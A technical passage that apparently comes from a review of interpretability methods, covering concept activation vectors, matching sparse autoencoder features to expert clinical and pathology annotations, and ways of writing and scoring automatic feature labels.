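Nicolson and colleagues show how much the choice of negative examples matters. They trained a melanoma classifier and made vectors for twelve clinical concepts that experts had labeled, including regular and irregular versions of the same structure. They also made vectors for three things that should not affect a diagnosis: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture. Each vector used 70 positive images.

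The linear classifiers for the clinical concepts were right only 50–65% of the time when the negatives were random images, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the researchers instead used images that experts had labeled as lacking the concept. Accuracy for the corners, borders and ruler was 80–90%.

The more accurate vectors had a different fault, in that those for opposite concepts were often the most similar to each other. The vector for regular vascular structures (visible blood vessels) had zero or negative similarity with every other concept except irregular vascular structures. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used random negative examples. They suspect that it arose because the two opposite concepts shared a set of negative examples.

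A small calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose one neuron rises when blood vessels are visible, and a second is positive if they are irregular and negative if they are regular. Images without visible vessels average (0, 0), those with regular vessels (3, −1), and those with irregular vessels (3, 1). Subtracting the average of the negatives from that of the positives gives these vectors, before scaling:

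| Negative examples | Vector for "regular" | Vector for "irregular" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible vessels | (3, −1) | (3, 1) | 0.80 |
| Random: half without vessels, a quarter of each type | (1.5, −1) | (1.5, 1) | 0.38 |
| The opposite type | (0, −2) | (0, 2) | −1 |

In the first row, both vectors mostly mean "vessels are visible". Random negatives cancel part of that shared meaning because half of them show vessels too. But a quarter of them show irregular vessels, so a perfect detector of irregular vessels would be only 87.5% accurate on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Nicolson and colleagues found much lower accuracies, which mixed negatives probably don't fully explain. The model may represent these concepts in a way that a flat boundary can't separate.

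The third row is a relative CAV. It isolates the difference between the two types but is meaningless for an image without vessels, so a team may need one vector for the presence of vessels and another for their type. The choice of negatives also affects what a vector for cardiogenic shock represents. If the negatives are random intensive care patients, the vector will mostly represent being in shock, whereas with septic shock patients it can capture what is specific to the heart's failure, provided the model has the data. The near misses in the written definition are therefore the natural negatives for testing a concept's boundary.

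The TCAV scores looked reasonable with either set of negatives, which is the most worrying result. Irregular and atypical structures had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers. A team that checked only whether the scores made medical sense would have accepted both sets of clinical vectors. But Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set could give meaningful scores, because one was barely accurate and the other probably didn't represent the named concepts.

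### Layers, related concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues recommend three further checks. The first is to repeat the test at several layers. In a synthetic dataset of colored shapes, the vector for "cross" was at least 93% accurate at every layer, yet its TCAV score for one class suggested a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. They also compared 16 concepts and 6 classes in a standard image classifier, and for 14% of the results at least a quarter of the layers gave a different direction from the rest. The ruler's score in the melanoma study also varied by layer, falling above the random baseline at one and below it at another. Layers can represent different aspects of a concept, so differing results don't prove that a vector is wrong, but they do rule out a simple statement about the whole model.

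The second check is for entanglement, which is when a vector for one concept also separates examples of another. In one version of the synthetic dataset, every red shape was a triangle, although triangles could also be other colors. The researchers tested a model's sensitivity to "red" for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. The model had correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on color. The score for red was still high, because the vector for red also partly represented "triangle".

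Clinical concepts often occur together, so some similarity between their vectors is expected. Experts can list beforehand which pairs should be similar and which should be opposed, and the team can compare that list with the measured similarities. In a model of shock, the vectors for high lactate and low blood pressure should probably be similar. If the vectors for "cardiogenic shock" and "septic shock" are just as similar, they have not captured the distinction that determines treatment.

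The third check is whether the vector depends on position. In many image models, each part of the vector corresponds to a region of the picture, so the length of each part shows how much that region counts. At the earlier layers, the vector for dark corners had its largest values in the corners, as expected. The vector for dark borders had its largest values mostly at the top, which suggested that the examples were lopsided. Randomly flipping the example images made the vector more accurate, although it remained lopsided. Time could cause the same problem in hospital records. If every positive example went into shock on the first day, the vector might represent early shock rather than shock in general.

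### Where the method stands

Recent research has done more to improve the statistics and controls around CAVs than to test CAVs with practitioners. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than a hundred pathology studies and found that concept methods, including TCAV, remain underused because expert annotations are expensive and experts disagree. They also warn that a model's version of a concept such as "stroma", the supporting tissue around a tumor, can differ from the clinical definition, and recommend checking the regions a model identifies against expert annotations.

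The size of a finding may also matter. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) used CAVs to alter chest X-rays and had more success with enlarged hearts than with atelectasis. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of reproducing and locating small details. Unclear examples could also have contributed, since the two radiologists in the study by Fytas and colleagues agreed least on atelectasis.

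The closest recent work with clinicians concerns language models. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions corresponding to the 17 chapters of ICD-9, a set of diagnosis codes used for billing. They built each direction by comparing discharge notes from one chapter with the rest, then added it to the model's activity while the model chose a chapter for a new note. This tests the effect of actually changing the activity, rather than only the sign of a gradient. Adding the direction raised the probability of the right answer by 4 to 8 percentage points in five Qwen models, more than random directions of the same size did. In six Gemma models, the effect was at most 2 points, and random directions worked about as well in two of those models.

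Two raters, a senior orthopedic resident and a medical student, then compared pairs of answers from one model without knowing how it had been prompted. Across 228 judgments, they preferred the answer with stronger activity along the relevant direction 56% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. This rose to 76% for the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activity. The raters did not assess whether the directions matched a clinical concept. ICD chapters are also much broader than the concepts clinicians use, and they don't always follow clinical logic. For example, ICD-9 puts cardiogenic shock under symptoms and ill-defined conditions instead of diseases of the circulatory system.

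Asking pathologists to name a CAV from images alone is a more direct test, but few studies have done this. For now, TCAV is best used to find concepts worth investigating, with a second method such as ablation to confirm that the model depends on them.

### Choices and warning signs

A user of TCAV has to make the following choices, and most bad ones leave a sign that a simple check can detect.

| Choice | Sign that it has gone wrong | What to try |
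|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | The inputs closest to the vector share a hospital, a scanner or a neighboring diagnosis instead of the concept | Collect examples from more sources and have experts review the closest matches |
| Source of the labels | The positive and negative groups differ more in some other concept than in the intended one | Match the groups on other concepts, using labels that did not train the model |
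| Negative examples | Vectors for opposite concepts are similar, or accuracy collapses on near misses | Use near misses as negatives, with a separate vector for whether the finding is present |
| Layer | Every score is exactly 0 or 1, or neighboring layers give opposite answers | Test several layers and report all of them |
| Number of runs | The average score changes noticeably with a new set of random negatives | Average more runs and report how many inputs are borderline |
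| Baseline | Vectors from random examples score as far from 0.5 as the concept does | Treat the result as no evidence of sensitivity |
| Related concepts to test alongside | A concept that should be irrelevant also has a high score | Compare the two vectors, then train one concept against the other |

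## Using expert annotations to find or train matching features

Cases annotated by experts can also link a concept to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A team can search a trained SAE for the features that best match the annotations, or use the annotations during training so that some features match them. Training this way makes a match more likely but changes the features, so searching is better suited to checking an existing model.

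### Scoring features as detectors

To search, a team treats each feature as a detector. It counts a case as positive whenever the feature fires, then compares the result with the annotations using three standard measures:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of cases where the concept is present and the feature fires. FP (false positives) is the number where the feature fires but the concept is absent, and FN (false negatives) is the number where the concept is present but the feature does not fire. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

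F1 is good for making a shortlist, but it doesn't show what kind of mistake a feature makes. In the earlier example of a cardiac unit with 200 patients, 50 were in cardiogenic shock. The feature that fires on 46 of the 50 and on four stable patients who take insulin has an F1 of 0.92. The feature that fires on all 50 and on six patients with severe infections has an F1 of 0.94. Both look like excellent matches for "cardiogenic shock", but the second scores higher even though it responds to shock in general. Someone would have to look at the false positives to see the difference.

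F1 also depends on how common the concept is. About 85% of the chest X-rays that radiologists reviewed for REVEAL-CXR showed airspace opacity, so a feature that fired on every image would have an F1 of 0.92 for that concept. Suppose a feature fires on 80% of cases with a concept and 2% of cases without it. Its F1 is 0.88 if half of all cases have the concept, but 0.42 if only 1% do.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, correct for this with a calibrated F1, which scores every concept as if it had the same prevalence π₀. They used it to match features of Google's language model Gemma 2 to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. If π is the concept's real prevalence, the calibrated score is:

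F1 (calibrated) = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN), where c = [(1 − π₀) / π₀] × [π / (1 − π)]

With the correction, the feature in the example gets the same score for the common concept as for the rare one. But the score still fluctuates widely when a concept has few positive cases, so tags with fewer than 50 posts were dropped.

### Lucky matches

Even a team that commits to one definition beforehand will find some matches by chance when it searches thousands of features. Suppose 10 of 200 patients have a rare diagnosis, and each of 2,048 features fires on 10 patients at random. Each feature has just under a 1% chance of firing on at least three of the patients with the diagnosis. About 19 of the 2,048 will do so, and the best match will probably fire on four. That feature has an F1 of 0.4 despite having nothing to do with the diagnosis. On 200 new patients, its F1 would average about 0.05.

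The remedy is to choose features on one set of cases and score them on another. Each of the 19 features that passed by chance has less than a 1% chance of reaching three on the second set, so on average only about 0.2 of them would pass both times. Any other choice that affects the score, such as how active a feature must be to count as firing, must also be made on the first set.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on a protein language model, which learns from amino acid sequences, and compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database. They used 25,000 proteins to choose features and another 25,000 to score them. In the best layer, 2,548 of roughly 10,000 features had an F1 above 0.5 for at least one concept in both sets, compared with 46 of the model's own neurons. When they repeated the procedure on a copy of the model with shuffled weights,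 no feature matched a biological concept, although hundreds matched single amino acids, which are already visible in the input.

The two sets came from a random split, so closely related proteins could have ended up in both. Hospital data has the same problem if images from one patient appear in both sets. Splitting by patient avoids this overlap, and splitting by hospital is stricter.

The protein features also show that matching rules can hide differences between a feature's boundaries and a concept's. One feature fires on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a stretch of protein hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall is 0.011 when counted by amino acid. Simon and Zou count a domain as found if the feature fires anywhere in it, which raises recall to 1. That rule is sensible for finding domains, but a biologist who used the feature's activity to map the domain would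 be misled. Three other features all matched the same kind of barrel-shaped protein, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to that kind. The other two fire on barrel shapes more broadly, but a cutoff of 0.5 gave them the same narrow label.

Some apparent false positives were caused by gaps in the annotations. One feature activated strongly on a protein for which Swiss-Prot listed no Nudix box, a short motif found in every other protein that strongly activated the feature. A second database did list the motif for that protein. Experts should therefore review a feature's false positives before the team counts them as errors.

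Another safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained SAE. Klotz and colleagues found that an untrained SAE's matching scores rise steadily with the size of its dictionary, because a larger dictionary has more features that could match by chance. They subtract this baseline from the trained SAE's score. The subtraction corrects the average but can't identify which matches arose by chance, so held-out cases are still needed.

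An untrained SAE may also be too weak a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs with either the feature directions or the activation patterns fixed at random values. These scored 0.87 on a standard measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and did about as well on two other tests. In a separate experiment on artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features. None of these experiments measured how well features match annotations, but the results are a good reason to include a partly random SAE among the baselines.

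### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match a concept on new cases and still respond to something else that appears alongside the concept. Klotz and colleagues found a feature that matched "sports ball" in photographs of everyday scenes. The four images that activated it most all showed tennis, and one had no visible ball.

To detect such cases, they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one annotated attribute. In 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, the generator changed one feature of the bird's appearance, such as a plain breast to a spotted one. In 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, it removed one kind of object. They then measured how often the matched features switched on or off:

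score = (average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed attribute)

If the features for "spotted" switch on in 60% of the pairs and those for "plain" switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a possible 2. The score for an untrained SAE was close to zero.

A blind recheck suggested that up to about 10% of the edited bird pairs contain an error. Features matched to attributes that the generator was meant to leave unchanged also changed state in about 21% of the bird comparisons and 12% of the scene comparisons. The researchers consider these rates low, though the rate for birds is about one in five.

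They also let a group of features match one concept, because an SAE may split a concept across several features. Suppose feature A fires on 30 of the 50 patients in cardiogenic shock and on nobody else, for an F1 of 0.75. Feature B fires on 28 of the same 30, so adding it doesn't raise F1. Feature C fires on 15 of the remaining 20 and on one patient without cardiogenic shock, and a detector that fires when either A or C does has an F1 of 0.94. The method picks the best single feature, sets aside the cases that feature covers, and finds the feature that best matches the rest. It stops when F1 no longer improves or the group reaches a set size, usually three. Groups matched concepts better than single features throughout. Chance matches are also more likely with groups, because 2,048 features can form about 1.4 billion groups of three.

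Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK SAEs trained on the activity of the image model CLIP for bird pictures, matching improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. For everyday scenes, matching leveled off at around 512 to 1,024 features, and beyond that the response to edits fell for three of the four SAE types.

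Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but the effect of size varied. With a second image model, DINOv2, the declines were mostly milder, and one type of SAE responded best to edits of bird pictures at the largest sizes. On the bird data, two types of SAE also became worse at rebuilding the model's activity as the dictionary grew, which suggests there was too little data for so many features. The best size for a hospital model could be quite different, so a team should test several sizes.

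A model may still represent a concept even if no feature matches it. Every SAE in the study scored well below simple classifiers trained on the same annotations and the model's raw activity. The raw activity therefore contained information about the concepts, but no small group of features captured all of it.

Editing hospital records this way would be much harder than editing pictures. Changing a record from cardiogenic to septic shock would mean altering the ultrasound report, the catheter measurements and the response to fluids together, and the result might not resemble any real patient's record. It would be more practical to use pairs of real patients who are alike in most respects but have different diagnoses, although each pair will always differ in more than the diagnosis.

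### Training features to carry the experts' names

If no feature matches a concept well enough, a team can train one to match it. *AlignSAE* (2025) first trains an ordinary SAE, then trains selected features to correspond to concepts from an outside list and leaves the rest to represent everything else. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the features of image models in a similar way. Its labels come from two other AI models, one that detects whether a concept is present and one that marks where it is. The resulting features correspond to human terms, but the labeling models determine which cases each term covers, so an expert would still have to check the features.

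*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) instead used annotations from pathologists. Gleason grading rates how aggressive a prostate cancer is by the shape of its glands. Pattern 3 has well-formed glands. Pattern 4 includes cribriform, fused and poorly formed glands. Pattern 5 includes tumor cells in cords or solid groups, and comedonecrosis (dead tissue at the center of a tumor structure).

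The annotations come from *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025). For each of 1,015 small tissue samples, called cores, three pathologists outlined the structures they saw. Agreement on which patterns were present ranged from a kappa of 0.23 to 1.00 across groups of pathologists. The pathologists could see each core's existing Gleason score while they worked. They were free to depart from it but mostly agreed with it, so their outlines are not independent of the grade.

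The system works in five steps:

1. An existing pathology model, UNI2-h, converts each square of tissue, 32 micrometers wide, into 1,536 numbers.
2. An SAE trained on 4,048 biopsy slides converts those numbers into 2,048 features, of which about 48 are active on an average square.
3. The researchers continue training the SAE on 812 annotated cores. For each of nine structures, a small added layer has to predict from the features what fraction of the three pathologists marked that structure in each square.
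4. Every structure has a gate for every feature, and training penalizes open gates, so each prediction comes to rely on few features. A feature takes a structure's name if its gate ends up more than half open.
5. A separate grading network receives all 2,048 features, named and unnamed, and predicts the Gleason patterns.

Step 3 keeps the pathologists' disagreement in the training data. If y is the fraction who marked a structure and p is the predicted fraction, the penalty for one square is:

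penalty = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

When two of three pathologists marked the square, y is 0.67. The penalty is then lowest, at 0.64, if p is also 0.67, and rises to 1.03 if p is 0.95. Training therefore discourages confident predictions where the pathologists were divided. Other terms in the loss penalize errors in rebuilding the original activity for both the cores and the biopsies. Without these terms, the features could come to match the annotations but stop describing the rest of the tissue.

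### What the named features detect

The procedure named 69 of the 2,048 features. Three of the nine structures were too rare to model reliably: single tumor cells, compressed or angular glands, and glomeruloid glands, which resemble the filtering units of the kidney. Each of these had at most 1,362 squares in which at least two pathologists had marked it, while every other structure had at least 3,956.

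For each of the remaining six structures, the researchers summed the activity of its named features to map the tissue. They scored the maps by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen square with the structure scores higher than a randomly chosen square without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Each core's map came from a version of the SAE that had not been trained on annotations by the group of pathologists who annotated that core.

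| Structure | Named features | Features most strongly linked to that structure | AUROC of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 16 | 0.921 |
| Cribriform glands | 24 | 20 | 0.899 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 10 | 0.759 |
| Cords | 15 | 14 | 0.949 |
| Solid groups | 12 | 3 | 0.943 |
| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 1 | 0.719 |

The feature counts in the table add up to more than 69 because some features belong to several structures. Solid groups and comedonecrosis share most of their features with cords, since the pathologists often outlined these structures together. The map for solid groups is accurate, but only 3 of its 12 features are linked more strongly to solid groups than to any other structure. The name "solid groups" therefore fits the 12 features together much better than it fits most of them individually, and a pathologist who inspected one of them would often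 see something else.

The cribriform map also worked on biopsies from another hospital, whose cribriform annotations were not used in training. Its AUROC was 0.849, slightly above the 0.822 of a network trained directly on the same annotations. The test covered only 31 slides from 21 patients, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.723 to 0.984. Much of the test involved separating cribriform glands from tissue that looks quite different. Among patches that all showed pattern 4, which include the tissue most easily confused with cribriform glands, the AUROC was 0.789, with an interval from 0.629 to 0.963. The map probably distinguishes cribriform glands from the tissue most like them, but how well is uncertain.

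An SAE's features can change from one training run to the next, so Zafeiriou and colleagues ran the alignment seven times, three of them with SAEs trained from scratch. For five of the six maps, the AUROC varied by less than 0.01. For comedonecrosis, which had the fewest named features, it ranged from 0.719 to 0.860. The other five maps are much more stable than individual SAE features tend to be, although this doesn't show that the same features appeared in each run.

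### Removing the named features

Even if the map is accurate, the grade might not depend on the named features. To test this, the researchers set all the features for one pattern to zero and counted how many squares the grading network still assigned to that pattern. For comparison, they also zeroed 20 random sets of unnamed features, matched to the named set in number and in how often they fire.

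| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in squares assigned, 506 slides | Same removal, 100 slides | Range for 20 random sets, 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

Each named set had a larger effect than all 20 of the random sets it was compared with. A set no different from the random ones would rank first about 5% of the time, so the size of the gap is stronger evidence than the ranking. Yeo and colleagues also compared their ablation with random removals, but found a less than twofold difference.

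The random sets are still not an ideal control. The 69 named features make up 3.4% of the dictionary but account for 42% of the activation in a typical square of tumor, compared with 12% in other tissue. An unnamed feature that fires as often as a named one may fire more weakly, or mostly outside the tumor. Removing it would then take away less of what the network uses to grade cancer, regardless of whether the feature has a name. A stricter control would use unnamed features that are as active on tumor as the named ones.

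When the researchers removed the features for well-formed glands, the network assigned 52% more squares to pattern 4 and 19% more to pattern 5. General damage to the network would be expected to lower those numbers as well, so the rise suggests that the removals did more than deprive it of signal. The rise also fits the features' names, since a tumor without well-formed glands should get a higher grade.

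The named features explain pattern 4 less well than the other patterns. Removing the cribriform features eliminated 32% of its squares, and removing those for poorly formed and fused glands eliminated 33%. Removing both sets left about half. Zafeiriou and colleagues conclude that some of the evidence for pattern 4 lies in unnamed features, and point out that glomeruloid glands, which belong to this pattern, have no named features. A pathologist who finds nothing on either pattern 4 map therefore cannot conclude that the network had no basis for its grade.

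Removing a feature tests whether the output needs it. To test whether their matched features could produce the expected output, Jørgensen and Hansen instead fixed each one at a high value while Gemma 2 followed unrelated instructions. Another language model then rated whether the text included the tag's topic. On that rating, the matched features did nearly as well as asking for the topic in the prompt, even when the researchers skipped a step that selected features for their effect on the output. The test covered only the 50 best matches in each setting, and the rating model sometimes gave no credit to text that was clearly on topic.

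### What training the match in leaves open

The Gleason system uses the pathologists' vocabulary from the start, with little loss of accuracy. In a matched comparison, a network that used the SAE's features was slightly worse at outlining patterns on the original hospital's slides than one that used UNI2-h's numbers directly. The network with SAE features was better at assigning the overall grade there and at outlining patterns 4 and 5 at another hospital.

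However, the continued training changed the SAE's features to fit the names. A good cribriform map shows that UNI2-h's activity contains enough information to detect cribriform glands, but not that the original SAE had a cribriform feature. A team can check for one by matching the annotations to the SAE from before the alignment, using held-out cores.

The ablation results also apply only to the network the researchers built on these features. Another grading model could give the same slides the same grades without using cribriform glands in the same way. A hospital that already has a grading model would have to run both the search and the ablation on that model.

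Most of the dictionary is also unnamed. The grading network uses 1,979 unnamed features alongside the 69 named ones, and the researchers kept the unnamed features so that the network wouldn't lose evidence that the annotations don't cover. Searching an SAE that has already been trained can also leave many features unmatched. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of two models of single-cell data, reports that 41–55% of features matched nothing in the biological databases it used.

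A feature's name may also fit less well when the images come from a different scanner. Zafeiriou and colleagues tested the system on biopsies that were each imaged on three scanners. The named features accounted for 38% of the activation on tumor with two of the scanners and 31% with the third. Agreement with the two pathologists who graded nearly all the slides was also lower on the third scanner, with kappa values of 0.66 and 0.63, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 on the other two. The researchers suspect the problem arises before the SAE, because a network without one was affected in more of the comparisons. Whatever the cause, the maps need to be checked again whenever the equipment changes.

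All of these tests used one pathology model and existing public datasets. No pathologist has yet graded biopsies with access to the maps, and the researchers propose such a study as a next step.

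## Writing automatic labels and scoring them

Expert annotations cover only the concepts people chose to annotate, so a language model, called the labeler, writes the labels for most features in a dictionary. A scorer, often the same model, then tests each label on other inputs. Experts usually take no part in either step, so the value of the scores depends heavily on how the team sets up the test.

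### Choosing examples for the labeler

The team first runs many inputs through the model and records how strongly the feature fires on each. In a language model, features fire on tokens (words or pieces of words), so an input is usually a token with some surrounding text. The labeler sees only a small sample of these inputs, typically a few dozen.

The simplest option is to show the labeler the inputs on which the feature fires most strongly, but these can make a feature seem more specific than it is, as they did for the Arabic script feature. Suppose a feature fires strongly on 20 patients who receive norepinephrine for cardiogenic shock, and weakly on 80 who receive it for other reasons. A labeler given the ten strongest examples will probably write "cardiogenic shock", which fits only a fifth of the patients. If the team instead sorts the 100 patients into quarters by activation and takes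 five from each, only about four of the 20 examples will show cardiogenic shock, and "norepinephrine infusion" becomes the more likely label.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, sampled from all four quarters in this way to label 16,384 features of Gemma 2. Paulo and colleagues (2024), as cited in *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), found that labels written from the strongest examples were more concise but often left out part of what the feature responds to, which supports sampling from all quarters.

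Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, found the opposite. They labeled the features of MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, and got slightly better scores when the labeler saw only the strongest tenth of firings than when it saw the full range. However, they also scored labels on strong firings, those in the top fifth. If they used the same test for this comparison, being wrong about weak firings would have lowered a label's score only a little.

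The prompt also affects the label. Bouzid and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 50 examples per feature, half of which made the feature fire. They included a number for how strongly it fired on each example and asked for the shortest explanation that fit the pattern. A short label is easy to read, but it leaves out the exceptions and near misses that define a clinician's concept.

### Predicting the firing from the label

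Scorers use several kinds of test:

- In detection, the scorer reads the label and an input, and judges whether the input contains what the label describes.
- In fuzzing, the input also has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.
- In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.
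- In embedding scoring, a smaller model turns the label and the inputs into lists of numbers. The score measures how reliably inputs that make the feature fire are closer to the label than other inputs are.

A label can score well on detection but badly on fuzzing. According to Kim and colleagues, such a label has probably captured the general context but missed the specific words that activate the feature.

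As in a search for matching features, the test needs fresh cases, and Bouzid and colleagues split their data by patient. This separation can fail unnoticed. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that delphi, an open-source labeling program, restarted its random number generator between labeling and scoring, so the labeler had already read 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature.

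The test also needs negatives, inputs on which the feature doesn't fire. Teams usually pick these at random, which makes the test easy. Suppose a feature fires on every patient in cardiogenic shock and on nobody else, but the labeler calls it just "shock". If 4% of the randomly chosen negatives have another kind of shock, the label correctly predicts all of the firings and 96% of the non-firings, for an average of 98%. If all the negatives are instead patients with septic shock, the label wrongly predicts firing for every one of them, and the average drops to 50%, no better than guessing. Near misses are therefore better negatives for checking a label's boundary, as they are with concept activation vectors.

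### Features that seldom fire

Most tests are balanced, meaning the feature fires on about half of the inputs. In real data, a typical SAE feature fires on a small fraction of inputs, so a score from a balanced test can be misleading about how well the label works in practice.

Suppose the scorer judges that a label fits 90% of the inputs on which the feature fires (hits) and 5% of those on which it doesn't (false alarms). It is right about 90% of the first group and 95% of the second, so it scores 92.5% on a balanced test. Now suppose that the feature really fires on 1% of inputs, and apply the same label to 10,000 of them:

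| | Label fits | Label doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Feature doesn't fire | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The label fits 585 inputs, and the feature fires on 90 of them, or about 15%. In general, if the feature fires on a share π of inputs, and h and a are the rates of hits and false alarms, then:

share of fitting inputs on which the feature fires = hπ / [hπ + a(1 − π)]

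Which figure matters depends on how the label is used. A doctor who sees the feature fire on a patient can rely on the label, because it fits 90% of firings. The 15% matters more to a researcher who takes the feature to be the model's representation of cardiogenic shock, because the feature fires on only that share of the patients the label describes. The label is probably too broad, and the feature may respond to only one special case of the concept.

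The scorer could also be at fault. If it wrongly judged that a perfect label fits 5% of unrelated inputs, the result would be the same 15%. Errors of that size are plausible, because when Puri and colleagues compared raters, GPT-4o mini disagreed with the larger GPT-4o on 7% of the texts in which GPT-4o had found no trace of the concept. Someone who knows the subject should therefore read a sample of the false alarms before the team rewrites the label.

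A balanced test can establish little about the label of a rare feature. For example, one MAIRA-2 feature has the label "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm" (one half of the breathing muscle sits too high). The label's F1 was 0.97, among the best in the study, but the feature fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples. Bouzid and colleagues aimed for 100 non-firing samples in each test, and a label with a false-alarm rate of 1% has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 such samples. At that rate, the label would also fit about 5,000 of the 500,000 samples on which the feature doesn't fire, so the feature would fire on at most 3% of the samples that the label describes. The label may well be much better than that, but the test can't show it. A more informative test would search an ordinary random sample for inputs that fit the label, then count how many of them make the feature fire.

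### Four separate measures

A single score can't show what is wrong with a label, so Puri and colleagues built FADE, a set of four measures that all use a language model as the judge.

Clarity tests whether someone could use the label to activate the feature. The judge writes new texts that fit the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activation on them with its activation on random natural texts. If p is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more strongly than the random one, then:

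clarity = |2p − 1|

Responsiveness uses the same formula but compares natural texts with each other. The judge rates each text as clearly showing the concept, partly showing it or not showing it, and the researchers discard the texts that partly show it.

Purity uses the same rated texts but penalizes a feature for firing strongly on texts without the concept. The researchers rank the texts by activation, calculate precision at each text that shows the concept, and average these precision values.

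Faithfulness tests the effect on the model's output. The researchers set the feature to a range of values and measure how often the model's continuations show the concept. If R₀ is that share with the feature at zero and R is the highest share at any other setting, then:

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or zero if R is below R₀

A feature can score high on responsiveness and low on purity. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts show the concept, and they rank 11th to 20th by activation. Each of them outranks 980 of the 990 other texts, so responsiveness is 0.98. But purity is only 0.33, because the ten texts with the highest activations don't show the concept.

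Puri and colleagues applied the measures to 1,000 features from an SAE trained on Gemma 2. They compared labels they had written with those on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with their labels and test results.

| Measure | Neuronpedia's labels | Labels by Puri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.60 | 0.69 |
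| Faithfulness | 0.17 | 0.17 |

They had used FADE's results to improve their prompts, so the comparison is probably biased toward their own labels. Clarity was lower than responsiveness and purity for both sets of labels. In one of their examples, a feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but its label is just "belt". Natural texts that strongly activate the feature contain the word, so responsiveness and purity are high. But a judge that writes new texts about belts will mostly write about clothing, which won't activate the feature, so clarity is low.

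Their labels scored lower on all four measures for an SAE with four times as many features, and clarity fell to 0.46. They suspect that the larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, which makes each one harder to describe. Purity was 0.35 when the smallest model they tried wrote the labels and 0.73 when GPT-4o did. Showing the labeler 50 examples instead of 5 raised purity only from 0.67 to 0.71.

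Simulation scores missed much of this. In a separate test on the neurons of a Llama model, Puri and colleagues selected the 10% of neurons whose labels had the best simulation scores. These labels were only marginally better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

The low faithfulness scores suggest that a label describing what activates a feature often describes the feature's effect poorly. When the researchers wrote labels from the words that a feature makes the model more likely to produce, faithfulness rose from 0.21 to 0.29 and clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.38. The original labels scored 0.17 for faithfulness in the table and 0.21 in a second evaluation, so small differences in faithfulness mean little. The faithfulness measure also uses the best of several settings, so random variation alone can push it above zero, and it can't detect a feature that suppresses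 a concept.

FADE covers three of the four claims that a label can make. Its clarity and responsiveness measures relate to prediction, purity to single meaning, and faithfulness to dependence. Purity is a loose test of single meaning, because a feature that responds to two unrelated things can score well if its label lists both. None of the measures checks whether a label matches the boundary that practitioners draw. Puri and colleagues deliberately leave this out because they aim to check that a label describes the feature, whether or not the feature follows a human category. For example, if a judge applies "cardiogenic shock" to every patient in shock and the feature also fires on every patient in shock, the label can score highly on all four measures.

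### Scores that don't require the label

The way a program builds its test can also reveal the answers. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. When a feature fired on a text, the program cut out 17 tokens around the strongest firing, which was on the middle token in 91% of these examples. The program then marked the tokens on which the feature fired strongly, nearly always including the one with the strongest firing. In texts on which the feature didn't fire, it marked tokens at fixed positions, which almost never included the middle one.

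Chen therefore tried answering "yes" whenever the middle token had a mark, ignoring both the label and the text. This rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on firing and non-firing inputs) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Non-firing texts had 3.6 marks on average and firing texts had 1.9, so Chen also tried a rule that used only the number of marks. It scored 0.969.

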